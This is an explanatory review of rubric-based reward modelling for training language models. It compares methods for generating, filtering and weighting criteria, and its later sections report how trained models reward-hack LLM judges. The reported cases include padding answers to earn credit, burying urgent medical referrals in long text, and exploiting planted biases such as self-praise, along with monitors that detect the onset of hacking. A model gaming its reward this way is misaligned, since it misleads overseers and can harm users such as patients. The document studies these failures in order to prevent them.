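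Training on preferences also requires deciding whose preferences to use. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) had an LLM judge score texts for novelty and for whether their expressions made sense in context. Both experts and crowdworkers tended to prefer texts with higher novelty scores, but only the crowdworkers tended to prefer texts that scored higher for making sense. The LLM judge may have mistaken some unusual but effective phrases for nonsense, and the crowdworkers may have made the same mistake. If so, a reward model trained on the crowdworkers' choices would steer a writer away from phrases that experts accept, and collecting more choices from crowdworkers wouldn't correct this.

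## Criteria learned from comparisons

Developers can derive written criteria from collected preferences instead of training a reward model directly on those preferences. A language model describes what separates the chosen outputs from the rejected ones, and the developers keep the criteria that lead a judge to the same choices. *Inverse Constitutional AI* used this approach to find one short list of principles for a whole set of choices. Newer methods mostly fit the criteria to each request, so the criteria can be much more specific.

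### From one choice to a rubric

In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) give a language model a request, two answers and a label marking the better one, and ask it to write a rubric with two kinds of criteria. Hard rules cover what the request explicitly demands, such as a word limit. Principles cover qualities that the request leaves unstated, such as sound reasoning. The model then reads the rubric with both answers and decides which answer fits it better. If that decision contradicts the label, Liu and colleagues discard the rubric.

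Suppose the clinic tries this with its two letters. The label favours B, the 230-word letter that most evaluators preferred. The language model could produce any of these rubrics:

| Rubric | Letter it favours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| States the result correctly, says what to do next, has fewer than 200 words | A | Discarded |
| States the result correctly, says what to do next, explains what the result means | B | Kept |
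| States the result correctly, says what to do next, has more than 200 words | B | Kept |

The last two rubrics both pass, although only one gives a good reason for preferring B. The clinic needs another pair to tell them apart. If its evaluators prefer a 180-word letter that explains the result to a 260-word letter that doesn't, only the rubric about explanation still matches their choice. Liu and colleagues check each rubric only against the pair that produced it. They then train a model on the rubrics that pass, drawn from a large, varied collection, so a reason that fits only one pair by accident should have little influence. A reason that fits many pairs, such as a general preference for length, would still influence the model.

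Useless rubrics can also pass by luck. Suppose 60 of every 100 rubrics are sound and lead the language model to the right label 90% of the time, while the other 40 are useless and the model guesses correctly half the time. Then 54 sound rubrics and 20 useless ones pass, so the share of useless rubrics falls only from 40% to 27%.

Liu and colleagues trained one copy of a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write rubrics and another to judge with them. Together they averaged 68.5 across ten sets of comparisons, against 58.9 for the original model when prompted to do both jobs. In one case, a user wanted a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs. Two other reward models chose a vivid response that ran on into unrelated material. The trained judge checked the paragraph limit first and chose the response that kept to it, so vividness couldn't make up for breaking the limit, whereas it could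 in a weighted sum.

They also used these two models to label pairs for DPO, and compared the resulting model with those that Viswanathan and colleagues had trained. On AlpacaEval with a correction for length, the new model won 50.5% of comparisons, against 41.5% for the model trained with the Skywork reward model and 37.1% for the one trained with checklists. Without the correction, the new model won 38.8%, and the model trained with Skywork led.

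### Training the rubric writer and the judge together

In OpenRubrics, the rubric writer learns by imitating rubrics that passed the filter, and is not directly rewarded for writing rubrics that help the judge. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that reward in a system called Rubric-ARM. The writer produces a rubric from the request alone, and the judge uses it to choose between two answers. Whichever model is being trained earns a reward of 1 if the choice matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. The judge gets a further reward for addressing every criterion in the required format.

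Xu and colleagues first freeze the writer and train the judge, then freeze the judge and train the writer, and repeat. If both models changed at once, a wrong choice could come from a bad rubric or from bad judging, and neither model would get a clear training signal. They train the judge first because early rewards are noisy when the writer is still trying out very different rubrics. Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8 on the same ten sets of comparisons, against 70.1 for the OpenRubrics models.

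However, the main reward depends only on the final choice, so a rubric can earn it by giving the wrong reason for the right choice. The two models could also come to rely on wording that works between them but is of little use to another judge.

### Adding criteria during training

Someone who writes a rubric before training can't anticipate everything the model will later produce. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, with a rubric that awards nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that usefully adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide gets the same full marks as one that adds an irrelevant remark about solubility.

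Their method looks for such differences during training. For each request, it pairs eight responses from the current model with eight from an earlier version. The language model o3-mini lists meaningful differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. The method removes duplicates and adds the remaining criteria, about eight, to the human-written ones before the responses are scored. Some criteria therefore emerge only from the outputs, as they do when people's criteria change while they mark. But no person says which response is better, so each new criterion reflects o3-mini's judgement.

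Rezaei and colleagues trained the same small model with different rewards. All the figures below come from LLM judges. The first column is the average rubric score on new requests, and the others are win rates:

| Source of the reward | Score on human-written rubrics | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
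| LLM judge's overall rating | 58.8 | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 |
| Rubrics written by a language model | 58.8 | 39.5 | 28.2 | 51.5 |
| Rubrics written by people | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Human rubrics plus criteria from single responses | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| Human rubrics plus criteria from comparisons | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

The added criteria helped on every measure, but length accounts for much of the improvement on AlpacaEval. They raised the win rate by 8.6 points over human-written rubrics alone, but by only 2.4 points after correcting for length. With the same correction, human-written rubrics alone produced no improvement over the starting model. Science questions with fixed answers give better evidence, because making an answer longer doesn't make it more correct. On GPQA, a set of such questions, accuracy was 34.5% with the judge's overall rating, 36.6% with rubrics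 written by a language model, 36.2% with human-written rubrics and 38.1% with the added criteria.

The last two rows of the table help isolate the effect of comparing responses, since o3-mini proposed the extra criteria in both. Comparing clearly improved results on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard but barely changed the score on human-written rubrics.

Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect an improvement. If the true quality of a response is a weighted sum of criteria and the rubric omits some of them, then

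$$\lVert g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{rubric}} \rVert \le S \times W_{\text{missing}} .$$

Here $g_{\text{true}}$ is the change that training on true quality would make to the model, $g_{\text{rubric}}$ is the change that training on the rubric makes, $W_{\text{missing}}$ is the total weight of the omitted criteria, and $S$ measures how sensitive the model's outputs are to changes in the model. If the clinic's rubric omits kindness (weight 4) and plain language (weight 2), adding kindness lowers the maximum error from $6S$ to $2S$. The result assumes that quality is a weighted sum, which Sibley and Sadler would reject. It also doesn't cover adding a mistaken criterion, such as one that rewards length.

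### How good the generated criteria are

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can write criteria as useful as people's. The researchers selected 1,147 pairs of answers with known human preferences. They favoured requests with several requirements, pairs in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, and answers with faulty reasoning. Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. The criteria include requirements that the request only implies, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people.

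Judges that used generated rubrics agreed with the human preferences about 58% of the time, and Zhang and colleagues report a gap of 27 percentage points between generated and human-written rubrics. This is strong evidence that people can state many useful criteria before they see any outputs, although the reviewers also tried some of the rubrics on other responses, so the criteria weren't written entirely without reference to outputs. It is weaker evidence against direct judgement, because the selection deliberately favoured pairs that language models get wrong when they judge overall quality.

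A poor rubric can be worse than none. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, had two small models write several rubrics for the same pair of answers, and GPT-5 rated the rubrics. The models then judged 300 pairs in which the worse answer tended to look more polished. The table shows how often they chose the better answer:

| Rubric given to the judge | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
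| Picked at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Rated good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Rated poor | 39.6% | 49.3% |

GPT-5 rated rubrics partly on how well they separated the better answer from the worse one, which probably exaggerates how much a good rubric helps. Still, the judges clearly followed the rubrics, even when these favoured the wrong answer.

Kawabata and Sugawara therefore use a stricter test than the OpenRubrics filter. Suppose a judge without a rubric gives the better answer a 60% chance of being better. A rubric that lowers this to 55% would pass the OpenRubrics filter, because the judge still picks the right answer. Kawabata and Sugawara count a rubric as helpful only if it raises the figure above 60%, and as misleading if it lowers the figure below 50%. They train the rubric writer to produce helpful rubrics, and the judge to recognise misleading ones and decide without them. With Qwen3-8B,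 average accuracy on four benchmarks was 78.5%, compared with 74.7% for a judge trained without rubrics. With the weaker Tulu3-8B, the method raised accuracy from 55.0% to 58.3%, still far below the 70.4% that the judge reached with rubrics from a much larger model.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, think generated rubrics fail because they describe good answers in general. "The answer is clear and complete" is often true of both answers in a close pair. Their method builds a bank of criteria from tens of thousands of human preferences by asking what tells the two answers in each pair apart. A small network then selects the criteria that suit a request, and a weighted sum gives the lead of one answer over the other:

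$$F = \sum_i \alpha_i w_i z_i .$$

For criterion $i$, $\alpha_i$ reflects its relevance to the request, $w_i$ is its general importance, and $z_i$ is the judge's comparison of the two answers, from −1.25 to 1.25. Suppose only letter B explains what the result means, so $z$ is 1.25 for explanation, and letter A states the result slightly more accurately, so $z$ is −0.25 for accuracy. If $\alpha_i w_i$ is 0.8 for explanation and 0.4 for accuracy, B leads by 0.8 × 1.25 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.9. Training sets the selector and the weights mainly by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, where $F$ is the preferred answer's lead.

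The method then returns to the pairs that it ranks wrongly or only barely correctly. A language model writes a plausible but worse answer for each and looks for criteria that expose the difference. This concentrates the bank on hard cases, whereas a search over all pairs would mostly find criteria that settle easy ones. Sun and colleagues tested several sources of criteria on RubricBench with the same judge, GPT-OSS-120B:

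| Criteria given to the judge | Agreement with human preferences |
|---|---|
| None | 55.2% |
| Rubric-ARM's | 52.0% |
| Its own | 59.0% |
| Support Vector Rubrics | 82.8% |
| Written by people | 83.1% |

Rubric-ARM had done well on other benchmarks, but here this judge did worse with its rubrics than with no rubric. Its own judge scored even lower with them, at 48.6%, so the change of judge doesn't explain the failure. Support Vector Rubrics nearly matched the human-written criteria overall but trailed them on safety (83.8% against 92.5%). One reason for caution is that its training preferences came from HelpSteer3, which also supplied some of RubricBench's pairs. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping text, but the two sets could still reflect the same annotators' habits.

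Agreement with expert rubrics is another standard. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) generate rubrics without preference labels by assuming that a strong model usually answers better than a weak one. They sample answers from GPT-5.1 and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, and remove any criterion that the weak model's answers pass clearly more often. They also have a language model write bad answers that the current rubric might overlook, then add criteria for the faults that a second reader finds.

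Tkachenko and colleagues used each rubric to rank eight models' answers and compared the ranking with the one from an expert's rubric. Rubricon's average rank correlation over four benchmarks was 0.428, against 0.393 for the next best method and about 0.17 for OpenRubrics, which had a smaller model and less information to work with. For eight answers without ties, the squared differences in rank from the expert's ranking add up to 84 on average for a random ranking and to about 48 at a correlation of 0.428, which is still a lot of disagreement. On RubricBench, Rubricon agreed with human preferences 59.8% of the time, even after Tkachenko and colleagues left out pairs with nearly equal scores.

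They recommend that experts review every generated rubric. Expert rubrics are imperfect too. Tkachenko and colleagues excluded one set of chemistry rubrics partly because its criteria were vague, and found that human-written answers in HealthBench didn't score highly on the physicians' own rubrics.

### Biases in the preferences

Criteria kept because they reproduce preferences can also reproduce the flaws in those preferences. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *Open Rubric System* that such criteria reflect the leanings of particular annotators or models. The concern about models applies to OpenRubrics, because two reward models ranked the answers to its science and medical questions. If those models favoured long answers, the rubrics could include that bias as a reasonable-sounding criterion such as "gives a thorough explanation".

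Learned criteria aren't necessarily biased. Support Vector Rubrics did well on RubricBench, where the worse answer was often longer or better formatted, so its criteria evidently didn't simply reward length. But if the annotators for the training and test data share a bias, a test against human preferences can't detect it.

Jia and colleagues start from stated principles instead. Their "meta-rubric" is a written guide to making criteria, listing what to prioritise and which failures are unacceptable. For each pair of answers, a language model lists the important differences and uses the guide to write weighted criteria about them. It isn't given a preference label. It then scores the difference between the answers on each criterion from −2 to 2, and a program calculates the weighted average. If B is much better than A at explaining the result (2, weight 5) and slightly worse at being concise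 (−1, weight 2), the average is (10 − 2)/7, or about 1.14, in B's favour. Separate checks cover anything a program can verify, such as a word limit.

With the same judge, comparing the answers directly instead of scoring each one alone raised accuracy from 86.1% to 90.7% on the RewardBench v2 benchmark and from 76.2% to 82.3% on a set of Chinese preferences. Writing the criteria before seeing the answers lowered accuracy to 86.2% and 75.5%. Jia and colleagues then trained a model with each kind of reward, and its average score over five tests was 68.4 with an ordinary reward model, 69.4 with criteria applied to single answers and 71.3 with criterion-by-criterion comparison. Without one of the tests, JudgeMark-v2, the gain of criterion-by-criterion comparison over the ordinary reward model falls from 2.9 points to 1.0.

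Human preferences still shaped the general guide a good deal. To improve it, Jia and colleagues had a model add, delete and change principles, and kept the versions that best reproduced about 2,000 human preferences. This raised accuracy on RewardBench v2 from 85.4% to 90.7%. Fitting one guide to 2,000 choices is less likely to pick up the quirks of a single pair than fitting a rubric to each choice, and people can read the whole guide. It could still reflect a bias that most of the annotators shared.

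### What the criteria replace

These methods replace some direct judgement, because once the clinic has extracted good criteria from its evaluators' choices, an LLM judge can apply them to thousands of letters that no evaluator will read. But the evaluators' choices remain the standard in OpenRubrics, Rubric-ARM, C2 and Support Vector Rubrics, which keep a criterion only if it helps a judge reproduce those choices. Methods without preference labels take their standard from another judgement, such as o3-mini's assessment of which differences matter or the assumption that stronger models write better answers.

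This kind of summary can't correct the evaluators by itself, because the filter discards any rubric that disagrees with them, even if B's length swayed them. But people can read the surviving criteria, as they can the principles from *Inverse Constitutional AI*, and delete one such as "has more than 200 words". Support Vector Rubrics offers only part of this advantage, because people can read its criteria but its weights come from training.

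The summary also loses any preferences that the judge can't apply from written criteria, and it can go out of date. If the clinic's model starts opening every letter with the same comforting sentence, a judge using criteria extracted from older letters may not penalise it. The clinic would then need evaluators to compare some of the new letters and say which they prefer.

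## What happens when models are optimised against written criteria

A rubric can rank existing work well without covering everything that matters, because careful writers tend to do many things well at once. Suppose the clinic scores its letters from 0 to 10 on the qualities in its rubric, and again on the qualities that the rubric omits, such as kindness:

| Letter | Listed qualities | Omitted qualities | Total |
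|---|---|---|---|
| First ordinary letter | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Second ordinary letter | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Third ordinary letter | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Letter from a trained model | 10 | 2 | 12 |

The rubric covers only the first column, but it still ranks the three ordinary letters correctly. Training breaks the link between the columns because it rewards any change that raises the first, regardless of the effect on the second. The trained model's letter gets the highest rubric score but is worse than the third ordinary letter.

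A letter can also score well without meeting the criteria. The clinic's LLM judge might wrongly accept "get in touch if you are worried" as telling the patient what to do next, when a better judge with the same rubric would not. But if a letter is cold and the rubric doesn't mention kindness, even a perfect judge has to give it full marks. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tests for judging errors by comparing the training judge with stronger judges that use the same rubric, and for omissions from the rubric by comparing strong judges' verdicts with and without it.

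### Over-optimisation of both kinds of reward

Reward models trained on preferences have the same weakness. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton optimised outputs against such reward models and tracked a separate "gold" reward from another model standing in for human judgement. The gold reward rose and then fell as optimisation continued, as Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) recount in *Rubric Dropout*. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Developers can counter it by collecting new human preferences on the model's latest outputs and updating the reward model, but this is slow and expensive.

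Yang, Guo and colleagues ran a similar test on rubrics. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored against physicians' criteria the model's answers to 1,000 difficult HealthBench questions. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. In a separate run on science questions, Claude's score fell 22 points from its peak. A constant difference in leniency between the judges wouldn't make their scores move in opposite directions. However, Claude's errors could have changed as the answers changed, and no person checked the decline.

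Both rubrics and preference-trained reward models can be over-optimised. These experiments used different models and tasks, so they don't show which kind of reward fails sooner.

### Accuracy among the best outputs

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors in ranking the best outputs, and that good rubrics can reduce those errors. They analyse training that maximises a reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The size of the penalty is $\beta$, so a smaller $\beta$ allows more optimisation. Let $u$ be a response's score, expressed as a percentile (from 0 to 1) among the original model's responses, and let $q(u)$ be the percentile of its true quality. The trained model's chance of beating the original is then

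$$\text{win rate} = \frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}.$$

This is an average of true quality that gives high-scoring responses much more weight. At $\beta = 0.1$, the top tenth of scores carries 63% of the weight. The formula gives these win rates for a perfect reward and for two that put half the responses in reverse order:

| $\beta$ | Perfect reward | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed |
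|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 57% | 56% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 99% | 51% |

Mistakes in ranking bad responses hardly matter. But if the ranking of the best half is reversed, the win rate rises from 50% at first and then falls almost all the way back, much like Gao's curves.

The formula assumes that equally good responses always get the same score. It therefore does not cover a rubric that favours the longer of two equally good answers, an error that training might exploit. It also does not cover ties between responses of different quality, which a rubric produces whenever several good answers meet every criterion. The theorem shows where accuracy matters most, but it does not show that rubrics are accurate there.

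A weak model rarely writes excellent answers, so developers have to take examples from stronger models. A reward model trained on these examples may learn the stronger models' style, whereas a rubric can be limited to what makes the answers good. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write a rubric for each question, then compare two high-scoring answers and add criteria that distinguished them. In one medical example, two good answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion about urgent imaging.

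They trained a model with each version of the rubrics. The first two columns of results below are for medical questions, and the last two come from a separate test of how often the rubrics identified the better of two answers, with ties counted as errors:

| Rubric | Win rate | HealthBench score | Accuracy on strong answers | Accuracy on weak answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the question alone | 21.7% | 0.300 | 40.3% | 66.2% |
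| Refined with one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 0.291 | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Refined with one pair of better answers | 26.5% | 0.316 | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Refined with four pairs of better answers | 31.4% | 0.335 | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Refined with four pairs from varied strong models | 34.4% | 0.351 | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Better examples mostly improved the rubrics' accuracy on strong answers, as the argument predicts. The last row fits the argument less well, because the trained model improved even though accuracy on strong answers dropped slightly. Even the best rubrics identified the better of two strong answers less than half the time.

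GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates. Zhang, Wang and colleagues chose this design so that disagreement between the rubric writer and the judge wouldn't confound the results, but it means the win rates measure GPT-4.1's preferences. HealthBench is a more independent check because physicians wrote its criteria. With longer training, performance with the initial rubrics peaked early and fell quickly. The refined rubrics delayed the decline considerably but didn't prevent it.

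### Judges that give too much credit

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measured how judging errors grow during training. The researchers trained a small model on medical and science rubrics, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. On the untrained model's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority verdict of three leading models on 83% of criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92%.

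Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. A developer who knew only that GPT-4o-mini had 83% agreement on ordinary answers would have had little warning of this increase, because training rewards the model for answers that the judge wrongly credits.

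The judges made three kinds of error, in roughly equal numbers. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, inferred a point that the answer never made, or gave credit for a related topic. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many errors, in similar proportions.

### Rubrics that leave something out

Using the stronger judge didn't make the trained model's answers better overall. In medicine, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but the untrained model on 78.4% when judging without it. On a seven-point scale, the panel's ratings rose by 1.07 for completeness and fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

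One possible reason for the decline is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including something. In a sample of 500 prompts, criteria of this kind carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require a judge to verify a claim, or that rule something out, carried only 8.6%. After training, the model met 42.5% of the first kind, up from 27.6%, but 49.6% of the second kind, down slightly from 51.6%. This pattern doesn't prove that the imbalance caused the decline, and the researchers ran each set-up only once. They had checked the panel against human experts on individual criteria, but no people judged which answers were better overall. The usual preference for longer responses can't explain the result, however, since the trained model wrote the longer ones.

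*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar reversal when both measures were written criteria. After a small model was trained on medical rubrics, its score on HealthBench's criteria for each question, called coverage, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on a held-back set of criteria agreed by physicians, called appropriateness, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. These criteria include whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. When told only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the referral shouldn't be buried in a long text.

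Physicians had therefore described the missing quality in writing, even though training on other criteria had damaged it. This is evidence against the particular rubrics used in training, but not evidence that the quality can't be written down. An LLM, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, applied both sets of criteria, so "appropriateness" here means the physicians' standards as that model applied them.

The study also had two LLM judges compare answers without a rubric. The last column of the table shows how much training changed appropriateness in a separate test covering all four fields:

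| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model | Change in appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% | −28.9 |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% | −7.1 |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% | +16.0 |

In dialogue and writing, both judges preferred the trained model, though GPT-5.6-luna did so only narrowly in dialogue. The writing result is surprising because critics of rubrics would expect creative work to suffer most. The researchers suggest that the model may have worked the extra material into the text instead of tacking it on, but they haven't explained the result. In science, the two judges disagree almost completely, so whether training helped depends on which one is right. Human experts would have to settle that, but none took part in the comparison.

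### Making criteria depend on one another

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the loss in medicine to the weighted sum. Before any training, the researchers edited the model's answers to 300 medical cases and recalculated the reward. Naming an item from the rubric without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A model could therefore raise its reward by mentioning one more item, even if it left out the most important advice.

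Their remedy, protocol-level rubrics, gathers the criteria into two to five groups. A group counts only if the answer meets all of its criteria:

$$r = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{j \in k} c_j}{\sum_k W_k},$$

where $c_j$ is again 1 or 0 for each criterion, and $W_k$ is the total weight of the criteria in group $k$. The clinic could put the correct test result and the instructions in one group, with a weight of 8, and leave the word limit by itself with a weight of 2. A short letter with clear instructions and the wrong result would then score 0.2 instead of 0.5. The method also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care.

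The researchers compared several ways of combining the medical criteria:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Protocol-level rubrics | 36.8 | 35.0 |

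Shorter answers barely helped, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. Changing how the judge combined the criteria helped much more, even when their wording stayed the same. But the best method recovered only 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost, and its answers were still about three times as long as the untrained model's. Material that earns credit in one group of criteria can still make up for a failure in another.

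In medicine, an overall rating guided by the original list did about as well as the new rubrics, which agrees with Gunjal and colleagues' results. In science, however, grouping or overall rating with the original wording recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, compared with 7.5 for protocol-level rubrics.

Grouping also makes the judge's task harder, because each group is a compound criterion and LLM judges often give credit for a compound criterion when an answer meets only part of it. A weak judge could therefore undo some of the benefit of grouping.

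A model trained to imitate the good answers supplied with the rubrics scored 66.3 on appropriateness, higher than models trained with any of these rewards. However, it lost about five points on each of two question-answering tests in medicine and science. A developer with enough good examples might prefer to train on them directly when clear medical advice matters most.

### Varying and repairing the rubric

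As a remedy, Yang, Guo and colleagues propose removing some criteria at random. At each training step, their method drops a chosen share of the rubric's criteria and scores all the responses to a prompt on the rest. If the clinic's model learns a stock phrase that satisfies a criterion about tone, the phrase earns no reward whenever that criterion is missing. Over many steps, the average reward still favours the same qualities, but a response is rewarded less reliably if its advantage depends on one criterion than if it is better in many ways.

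Randomly dropping criteria from a rubric is less effective when some of them are near-duplicates. If a rubric lists the same requirement twice and each copy independently has a 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear only 25% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore also tested dropping similar criteria together, so that the requirement disappears 50% of the time. This improved the results further.

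The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model when the method dropped about half the criteria independently:

| | Medicine, best score | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best score | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Half the criteria dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

The benefit comes mostly after scores peak. A developer who could stop training at the peak would gain almost nothing in medicine and 2.3 points in science. Scores still declined after the peak, but by less. Dropping 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results in medicine than using the full rubric.

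Random dropping can't add a quality that the rubric omits. The stronger judge also scored answers against written criteria, so the results don't show whether people or rubric-free judges would prefer the new answers.

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for omissions in a rubric before training begins. One language model writes a deliberately bad response that meets every criterion, and another confirms that the fault is serious. The system then revises the rubric so that the response no longer gets full marks, and repeats the process for up to seven rounds. In a simple example, a rubric requires only that an answer name Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia passes. The revised rubric also checks where the answer places Paris. At the clinic, the first model might write a cold letter that meets all three criteria, and the system would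 then add a criterion about kindness.

On nine sets of paired responses, the repaired rubrics identified the better response 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the request and 74.0% for those refined by the method from *Chasing the Tail*. Writing an actual bad response seems to matter, because accuracy fell to 71.7% when the first model only described possible faults. The number of criteria barely changed, so the gain didn't come from longer rubrics.

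With GPT-4.1 as the judge, models trained with the repaired rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons with other rubric-writing methods, including every comparison that corrected for length or style. Yang, Zhang and colleagues call the evidence against reward hacking indirect, and a better final score doesn't show whether quality would decline with longer training. The method also depends on direct judgement, because a model has to identify bad responses that meet every criterion. If it doesn't identify a cold response as bad, the clinic's rubric will still have no criterion for kindness.

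### Detecting the onset of hacking

A developer can also look for the point at which training stops helping. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes a measure that needs no outside judge. The model writes responses with the rubric in its instructions, and the researchers calculate how much less likely it would be to write the same responses without seeing the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's rubric score. GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising until the end of training or very close to it, so it wasn't a useful signal for when to stop.

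This measure can show that a judge has become unreliable, but not that the rubric omits something, because it uses the rubric as its standard. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the difference kept shrinking to the end, even though the panel preferred the untrained model when judging without the rubric.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, created a test for reward-hacking detectors by giving a judge biases they had chosen. For example, they added 0.5 to the reward of any response that praised itself. They also recorded the score without the bonus, so they could see when the two scores diverged as the model began to exploit the bias. Hacking appeared in six of eight runs. On medical questions, the model began exploiting a bonus for blessings at about step 68, but one for self-praise only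 at about step 460. It tended to exploit a bias sooner when the rewarded feature was already common in good responses.

They then built an LLM agent that compares outputs from different stages of training without access to the separate scores. Its estimates of when hacking began were off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step separately, missed the hacking in three runs. All six runs contained hacking, so these figures don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each run also had only one added bias, whereas an ordinary judge may have several that nobody has identified. Even the score without the bonus came from an LLM judge, which could miss the same flaws as the rubric.
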